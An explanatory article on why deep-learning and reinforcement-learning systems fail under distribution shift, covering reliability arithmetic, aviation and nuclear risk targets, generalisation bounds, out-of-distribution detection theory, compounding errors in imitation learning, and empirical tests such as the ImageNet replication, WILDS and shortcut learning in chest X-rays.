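# Limits of deep learning and reinforcement learning in safety-relevant deployment

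## What a learned system is and what it means to rely on one

A learned system gets its behaviour from data, whereas most software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Deep learning does this using neural networks with many layers. It is now used in driverless cars, tools that read medical scans, speech recognition and chatbots. These systems can do extremely well in the conditions in which their makers trained and tested them, and then fail when the conditions change. When a failure could hurt someone, it matters how often the system fails and whether anyone could have predicted the failure.

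### Learning from examples

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another list, such as a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "cyclist". Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. Large networks have billions of weights. In supervised learning, people attach the right answer, or label, to every example, and a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a handful of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

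Written out, training looks for the function f with the lowest average loss over the n examples in the training set:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. Users care about a different quantity, the expected loss over every case the system will meet in use. Nobody has all those cases, so the average over the training set has to stand in for it, as the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. Training seldom brings the loss to zero. Even a network with zero loss on its training data comes with no guarantee for new images, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee.

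Developers set some examples aside before training and later test the system on them. This held-out test measures generalisation, which is how well the system performs on cases that were not in the training data. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, deep learning cut the held-out error rate from 26% to under 3%.

A held-out test can miss a model's flaws because its examples usually come from the same source as the training data. Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease. Held-out samples from the same patients and students would have produced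 the same high score. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

### Learning from reward, and language models

Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The designers specify a reward, a number that is high when things go well, and the system learns by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into an action, and training adjusts it to raise the total reward over time. A policy can also be learned by imitation, for instance of human drivers. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, was trained with reinforcement learning, as was a drone that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. The National Academies committee adds that human champions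 easily outflew the learned policy on a slightly altered track.

Language models combine these methods. In the first phase, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, where the word that actually follows serves as the right answer. The second phase prepares the network for use through supervised training on examples of good responses and through reinforcement learning. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Recent gains come increasingly from this second phase, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific assessment. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a database.

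### Three ways in which conditions change

A held-out test predicts how a system will perform in use only if the cases it meets there come from the same source, and in the same proportions, as the training cases. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Distribution shift is any departure from this assumption. Let x be the input and y the outcome the system should predict.

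Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), that leaves the meaning of each input, p(y | x), the same. For example, when a camera system trained on daytime pictures is used at night, the pixels look different, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.

In label shift, the frequency of each outcome, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, a test might flag 90% of people with an illness and 10% of people without it. In a clinic where half the visitors are ill, nine out of ten flagged people have the illness. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, the same test flags 9 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only one in twelve flagged people is ill, although neither the illness nor the test has changed.

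Finally, the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), can change. This is concept shift, which the University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* describe as a change in the mechanism that connects the two. In some regions of the United States, for example, "a coke" can mean any soft drink, so a system that takes orders correctly in one city will get the same words wrong in another.

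Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. Darkness changes the images themselves, so a monitor can detect it by comparing incoming images with the training images, even without the correct answers. When an old word takes on a new meaning, the inputs stay the same, so people can find the change only by checking outcomes.

The causes of the shift are mostly mundane. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, more fog than the designers planned for, a Celsius reading in a system that runs on Fahrenheit, and a car built for American roads but driven in Britain. Using the system can also cause the shift. If a lender favours applicants in Oxford shoes because people who wore them repaid more often in the training data, other applicants will soon start wearing them too. A learned policy can also fail because its actions have different effects than they did in training. For example,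 a car's tyres may lose their grip while the view from the car stays the same.

Engineers try to limit these problems by declaring an operating domain: the roads, weather, users or tasks for which a system is fit. Hodge and colleagues show the gaps this leaves, using the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so the safety claim doesn't cover it. A rare European sign is inside the domain but appears in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training. Robustness is the ability to keep performing well when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because an adversary changes them. It differs from generalisation, since a detector can do well on new daytime photographs and badly in fog.

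### Why a good average is not reliability

To an engineer, reliability is more than being right most of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) ties it to an intended function, a stated period, stated operating conditions and evidence, most of which an average accuracy figure leaves out. When someone changes the model, its tools or its instructions, the earlier evidence no longer holds for the affected parts, and they need testing again.

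Longer tasks fail more often even when accuracy per step stays the same. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and a task needs t correct steps in a row, it succeeds with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also solves the formula for task length, showing that the longest task a system can complete with success rate s has roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a trivial gain on a one-step test, but it increases the length of task the system can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

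The formula holds only if the error rate is constant, the steps are independent and nothing corrects a mistake. Real models can do better or worse than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and had them keep a running total as words arrived. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best model in that experiment had completed fewer than half its runs without error. Error rates rose during the runs, partly because earlier mistakes in the transcript made new ones more likely. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. One of these models, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps.

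Later evidence is also mixed. *LEAD* (2026) still describes rapid loss of accuracy over long sequences of simple steps, but *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a chain of 196 dependent tool calls that computes a checksum, in which repeating elementary operations and comparing the answers made the arithmetic reliable. The 82% therefore illustrates the effect of multiplication and does not forecast how a particular product will perform.

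Systems with the same average success rate can also fail in different patterns. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times and score its consistency as (2q − 1)², where q is the success rate on that task. They then average the scores over all tasks. Suppose one agent always solves 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other ten. Its accuracy is 90% and its consistency is 1. Another agent solves every task nine times out of ten, so its accuracy is also 90%, but its consistency is 0.64. People can learn to keep the ten bad tasks away from the first agent, but they can't avoid the second agent's failures this way because it may fail on any task.

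Then there is the cost of each error. Accuracy counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted file as one failure each. Both Rabanser and colleagues and Pan and colleagues use the classical formula instead:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × expected severity, given a violation

Two agents that fail equally often can do very different amounts of harm. If a formatting error counts as 1 unit of harm and a deleted customer database as 100,000, an agent that makes 10 formatting errors in 1,000 requests does an average of 0.01 units of harm per request. Replacing one of those errors with a deletion raises the average to about 100. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe.

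Using a second system to check the first helps less than one might hope, because both may miss the same errors. Two checkers that each miss 1% of errors would together miss one in 10,000 only if their misses were independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the miss rates without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

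How reliable a system needs to be depends on what can catch its errors before they have consequences. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

### What aviation and nuclear engineering demand

Safety engineers start with the severity of possible harm. The National Academies committee defines risk by how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and considers a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. In its guidance for large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator (FAA) sets an allowed probability for each class of failure.

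| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

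The last row amounts to one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the figure comes from taking a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together and dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

No flight-test programme could observe a rate that low, so manufacturers calculate it from the design. For example, if a hidden fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being present, and the further failure needed to cause a disaster occurs once in a million hours, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA also requires that engineering judgement support the numbers and that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to catastrophe. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can use development assurance,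 which means defining every requirement, checking that the set is complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets it.

Nuclear engineers express risk as a probability per year. Lecture slides by Proske give the US regulator's 1982 target for damage to a reactor core as 1 in 10,000 per year, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 range starts at the same figure. According to guidance on the website of the British regulator, ONR, a safety assessment of software cannot rely only on testing the finished code, because the quality of the specification, design and coding methods also matters.

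Learned systems fit this scheme badly. Nobody can write a full specification of "pedestrian" and check a billion weights against it, and the National Academies committee finds that established software safeguards are largely incompatible with technology that does not start from a specification. The committee also compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, which it calls excellent for that benchmark, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. It considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The comparison is loose because the ImageNet rate is measured per photograph, while the subsystem rate measures dangerous failures over time. A car that misreads one video frame may read the next thirty correctly, so a single error does not necessarily lead to a dangerous failure.

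Tolerable risk also depends on context, so aviation's standard of one fatal error in a billion hours is not right for every use. The natural comparison for a driverless car is a human driver, and human drivers make fatal errors far more often than that. A learned system can miss the aviation standard by a wide margin and still be safer than the person it replaces.

### Where overconfidence can sit

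A model, its user and the organisation that deploys it can each be overconfident, meaning more confident than performance warrants. A model is overconfident when, for example, the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Users are overconfident when they follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, which is called automation bias. An organisation is overconfident when it puts a system into service on the basis of a benchmark score. The National Academies committee thinks that systems have already reached the public without assurance that they were safe, and that machine-learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without examining all the risks. A careful user may catch an overconfident model's mistakes, but a hospital that accepts a vendor's accuracy figure without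 checking it may well teach its staff to do the same.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether such confidence is justified. Theorems establish what follows from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold on a given road or hospital ward. Controlled experiments on models or their users can isolate a cause, though usually in simpler conditions than daily use. Records of deployed systems can yield actual rates of harm if someone counted the miles driven or the patients treated as well as the accidents. Investigators can often reconstruct how a single crash or wrongful arrest happened, but they cannot learn from one case how common such failures are. Surveys and incident databases cover the widest range of cases, but they depend on what people noticed and chose to report.

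## What learning theory guarantees, and under which conditions

A model's error rate on a held-out test set comes from a sample, so it will differ somewhat from the error rate over all cases. Learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from data works, gives an upper limit on how large that difference is likely to be. This guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, but it requires conditions that often fail once a system is in use.

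### The guarantee behind a held-out test

Take a finished model that gets a share R of all cases from some source wrong. Its developers draw n cases independently from that source, and the model gets a share R̂ of them wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the chance of drawing such an unlucky sample that the inequality fails. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that gets 3% of those cases wrong therefore has a true error rate between about 1.6% and 4.4%, with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

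*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a short proof. Once the model is fixed, each test case is like an independent toss of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, limits how far the observed share of errors is likely to be from R. The proof doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the margin is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a one-line rule.

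Hoeffding's bound gives very accurate models a wider margin than necessary, because it allows for as much variance as a fair coin flip has. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) calls the bound extremely loose when the true rate is close to 0 or 1. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, uses a bound that takes the observed variance into account. For a model with 1% measured error on 10,000 cases, this cuts the upward margin from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.3, which is still far too wide to establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

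The margin also applies only to the average over all cases. If 100 of the 10,000 test images show children, the margin for children alone is almost 14 points.

Choosing among models weakens the guarantee too. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck. If a team fixes 1,000 candidate models in advance and tests them all on the same 10,000 cases, the margin that covers all of them at once is √(ln(2 × 1,000/δ)/(2n)), or 2.3 percentage points.

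Developers rarely fix their candidate models in advance. They look at a result, adjust the model and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) treats this habit as a central problem for statistical theory. After a few rounds the model depends on the test cases, and the coin-toss argument no longer applies. Cross-validation, common in small medical studies, has a related weakness. Researchers split the data into parts, or folds, and for each fold they train a model on the others and test it on that fold. Gorriz points out that the training sets overlap, so ten folds are not ten independent experiments.

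Repeated testing has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that when researchers built new test sets for heavily used image benchmarks, the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. One explanation is that developers act only on results that beat the previous best, which reveals less about the test set than the theory's worst case assumes.

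### When the cases come from somewhere else

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 30% at night, and 2% of the test images show night scenes. Its error rate on such a test set is about 1.6%, and a large enough test can estimate that rate to any desired precision. If a delivery company then runs the detector half the time at night, the error rate rises to 15.5%. The theorem still holds for the distribution that produced the test images, but the company's images come from a different distribution. Adding more test images from the original distribution would only make the 1.6% estimate more precise.

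Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what one can still say. They call the place the training data came from the source, S, and the place of use the target, T. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training procedure could produce. For a yes-or-no task and every classifier h in H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error rate in the new setting, which is the quantity of interest. The term ε_S(h) is the error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

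The divergence d(S, T) measures how much source and target inputs differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other on them. For any two classifiers in H, the frequency of disagreement on source inputs may differ from the frequency on target inputs, and half of d is the largest such gap over all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in H has low error on both source and target.

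The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the classifier that reaches this lowest total. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

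If the source error is 2%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%. The formula gives only an upper bound, so the actual error could be 2%.

Before deployment, developers can measure only some of this:

- Source error needs labelled cases from the source, which they have.
- Divergence needs inputs from both places but no labels. Developers can estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. They need to know where the system will run and be able to collect data there, so a storm or a new type of vehicle that nobody foresaw stays out of the estimate.
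- λ needs correct answers from the target, and developers usually lack these.

The regional meanings of "a coke" show why λ matters. Orders in two cities may contain the same words in the same proportions, so the divergence is zero, but λ can still be large because no single interpretation of "a coke" is correct in both cities.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a better algorithm cannot, in general, make up for the missing information. An algorithm without target labels has no guarantee of success unless the training and target inputs are similar and a single classifier works well on both. This remains true under covariate shift, where the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. A popular remedy gives more weight to the training examples that look most like target inputs. Ben David and colleagues describe pairs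 of tasks with identical available data in which this reweighting greatly improves results on one task and greatly worsens them on the other.

The bound has a practical weakness as well. Estimating the divergence from m unlabelled inputs per domain adds a further term:

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifiers in H are: it is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. If v and m are both one million, this term comes to about 21. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound then gives no information, even if the network works perfectly well in the new setting.

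Testing on a modest number of labelled cases from the target avoids most of these difficulties. With 1,000 independent cases from the new hospital or city, the held-out guarantee applies there directly, with a margin of about 4.3 points regardless of the divergence or λ. It holds until conditions change again. This is the statistical argument for external validation, which means testing a model on data from a place or time not used to build it.

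### Training for a shift in advance

Developers can train a model to withstand a shift instead of measuring the damage afterwards. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) derived guarantees for performance in the target environment and compared ordinary training with two robust methods. They measured the shift by Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the source data would have to move to match the target data.

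For ordinary training, the bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to that distance. Li and colleagues give an example where the loss itself grows this way, so a better analysis could not remove the dependence in general.

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against the worst distribution within a chosen distance r of the training data. If the target distribution lies within r, the part of the bound due to the shift disappears. If it lies further out, that part depends only on the distance beyond r. But a larger r also brings a larger penalty, because a model that prepares for many unlikely distributions performs worse on the likely one. Robust satisficing sets an acceptable loss and limits how quickly the loss can rise above it as conditions move away from those in training. Accepting a higher loss makes the model less sensitive to the shift.

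In theory, distributionally robust optimisation works better than robust satisficing when developers know the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but badly underestimate the size. Li and colleagues tested both on a stock-ordering problem in which demand turned out higher than in the training data. The robust policies bought more stock in advance and relied less on emergency orders. Robust satisficing cost less when early ordering was cheap and planners had greatly underestimated the rise in demand, but its advantage shrank as early ordering became more expensive.

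This problem is much simpler than driving, but the planners still needed some information about the coming change. Li and colleagues write that without such information, reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible. The National Academies committee adds that a single model built to withstand everything may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and suggests combining robustness with adaptation during use.

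Formal verification offers another kind of guarantee, a proof that one trained network has a given property for every input in a defined set. For instance, engineers might prove that no small change to the pixels of a given picture can alter the network's answer. The committee judged these methods to be orders of magnitude behind the vision networks then in use, since researchers had mostly tested them on small image collections. It also noted that a change in the weather is hard to express as a simple set of pixel changes.

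### Can a system learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Even if no model can handle every shift, a detector could at least flag unfamiliar inputs and pass them to a person. This is called out-of-distribution detection, and it is difficult because the detector has to recognize unfamiliar inputs after training only on familiar ones.

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when any algorithm could succeed at detection. It defines detection as learnable for a set of possible situations if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error in every situation in the set as the number of familiar training examples grows.

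Their basic requirement concerns α, the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. The best error that a single detector can achieve on the mixture must equal

(1 − α) × (best error on familiar inputs) + α × (best error on unfamiliar inputs)

In other words, one detector must be able to do both jobs as well as two specialised detectors could. This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose one blurred picture makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 10% of unfamiliar ones, and all other inputs are easy to tell apart. A detector that always accepts the picture can avoid all errors on familiar inputs, and one that always flags it can avoid all errors on unfamiliar inputs. But on an even mixture of the two, any detector errs on at least 5% of inputs. The detector should accept the picture if unfamiliar inputs are rare and flag it if they are common, but it cannot learn which case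 applies from training data that contain no unfamiliar inputs.

Therefore, no algorithm can learn detection for all possible situations. Fang and colleagues proved that this holds even among situations in which no input can be both familiar and unfamiliar, provided that H has a finite VC dimension and contains classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs. Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an unfamiliar input may fall into any of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to detectors that rank inputs by how familiar they look.

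In the same work, Fang and colleagues also show that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, fully connected networks can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that is of little practical help because the number of possible 28-by-28-pixel grey images has almost 1,900 digits. More usefully, they find that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

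Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought this picture too bleak, since detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the situation, with no limit fixed in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable. It is learnable if a minimum distance separates the two kinds of input, or if the probability of either kind varies smoothly from one input to the next. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, a single sample size is enough for every situation.

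So the disagreement is mostly about what real data look like. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. That is plausible when the detector has to pick out a photograph of a cat among chest X-rays, but a rare lung disease that looks much like a common one is closer to the cases in the impossibility theorems.

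### How small errors compound over many steps

A system that acts can also cause its own distribution shift. For example, suppose a policy learns to steer by copying a human driver. The human stays near the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few views from the edge. A slight steering error moves the car toward the edge, where the policy has little training data, so its next action is more likely to be wrong.

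Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a number on this in 2010. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in the situations that the expert meets, and T the number of steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. Assume the worst, that after its first error the policy is lost and gets every remaining step wrong. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and spoils T − t + 1 steps, counting step t itself. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

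Σ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, T

Each of the T terms is at most εT, so the total is at most εT². If the policy could recover immediately from every error, the expected number of errors would be εT.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, εT² is 1,000, so every step could go wrong. Without recovery, the exact average is about 368 wrong steps, because 37% of runs contain no error and in the others the first error usually comes partway through. With immediate recovery, the average is one. Over 100 steps, the averages are 4.9 and 0.1, so making the task ten times longer multiplies the average number of wrong steps by about 75 without recovery and by ten with it.

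*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, a method for teaching a policy to recover from its mistakes. The developers let the partly trained policy act, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add those answers to the training data and train again. A driving policy that drifts to the edge of the lane therefore gets training examples from there. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

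It bounds the extra cost at about uεT, where ε is now the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches. The factor u is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A car that drifts towards the edge of its lane can return within a few steps, so u is small. If a wrong turn sends the car off a bridge, even the expert cannot repair the damage, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again.

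Researchers disagree about how often plain copying makes the shortfall against the expert grow quadratically with T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert while acting. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that neural networks usually satisfy a further assumption, because they use the same weights at every step instead of learning a separate rule for each. They analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's action. They proved that, for a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall grows only in proportion to T, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the network can represent the expert's policy. If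 the expert's actions vary in the same situation, the growth can still be quadratic.

Experiments by Foster and colleagues agree with the more hopeful result. They trained networks to copy an expert in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and varied the length of the runs. With the total reward held to the same scale, the network's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. The results for generating text were similar but less clear-cut. In these experiments the network acted in the same simulated world as the expert, so the only shift in the situations it faced came from its own mistakes.

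## Tests of image and prediction models on new data

A held-out test reliably measures a model's accuracy only on new cases from the same source as the test data. To measure accuracy on other cases, researchers have to collect them and run the finished model on them. Accuracy can fall sharply even when researchers try to copy the original source as closely as possible.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

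Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set for the ImageNet collection of photographs. They took 10,000 new pictures from Flickr, the website that had supplied the originals, all uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers again followed the original instructions to pick out the pictures that showed the named object. The researchers then tested more than 60 models on the new set.

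Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The model that scored best on the old test dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, an early deep network, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%.

Chance could not explain a fall of this size, because the margin of error for 10,000 pictures is about one point. Another suspect was the habit of adjusting models to the test set. If that were the cause, later models should have lost the most, since their developers had had more years to adjust them. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, in percentage points,

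new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues add that this check would miss a loss that was the same for every model.

The remaining possible explanation was the choice of pictures. The share of workers who select a picture is a rough measure of how clearly it shows the object. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test, all with correctly labelled pictures from the same pool. When workers had selected the pictures 73% of the time on average, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The choice among correctly labelled pictures therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the usual design for images at the time) developed after AlexNet.

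The first version was meant to match the original pictures, which workers had selected 71% of the time. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching was biased. Each picture's rate was based on about ten workers, so it was a noisy estimate. A picture that 60% of all workers would select could get eight votes out of ten by luck and enter the new test with a rate that was too high. After they measured the rates again and corrected for the bias, 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Work described by Anzaku (2024) in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* suggests that pictures containing several objects, which could be more common in one set than the other, may explain some of the remainder.

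The correction makes the ImageNet result weaker evidence that models fail on equivalent new data, but it is still good evidence that a score depends on details of the test that few users would ask about. People seem less sensitive to such details. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and average human accuracy did not change significantly, even on the images hardest for the models.

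### Shifts between hospitals, regions and users

Conditions usually change more in practice than they did between the two ImageNet tests. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which the new cases come from different hospitals, cameras, countries or users.

A lower score on new cases does not prove that the shift caused it, because the new cases may be harder. For example, a model trained on pictures of European wheat fields may do badly on North American ones because the plants there stand closer together. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included North American pictures, and tested both models on the same North American fields. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the difficulty of the fields does not fully explain the first model's low score.

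| Task | What differs in the new cases | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year and region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Completing names in program code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments, worst group | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2% | 56.0% |

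The same check was not practical for every dataset. The 93.2% for tumours comes from slides at the training hospitals, so part of the gap between those and the new hospital could reflect harder slides at the new one. For toxic comments, the model was right 92.2% of the time across all comments, but only 56% of the time on one group of them.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to withstand shifts. One was a form of distributionally robust optimisation that focuses on the group on which the model performs worst. It raised the score for the worst group of comments from 56% to 70% but lowered accuracy in detecting tumours at the new hospital from 70.3% to 68.4%. None of the three methods beat ordinary training overall.

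These gaps are weak evidence of how common large gaps are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance dropped a lot. They left out others in which it did not, including one that tested object recognition in driving images from different places.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model may do worse at a new hospital because it has learned to recognise the hospital where it was trained. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

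A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because about 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital separately, so that identifying the hospital no longer helped, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

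Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The small metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right looked different at different hospitals, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on held-out images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score on held-out images rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut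 than the original drop, because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% interval around the original Indiana score of 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear loss in Indiana.

During the Covid pandemic, several teams took their positive and negative images from entirely different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted whether an image was positive. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

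DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images to see what the networks relied on. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with Covid and an X-ray of a patient without it. The network's predicted odds of Covid rose about a million-fold for the patient without Covid and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with Covid. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

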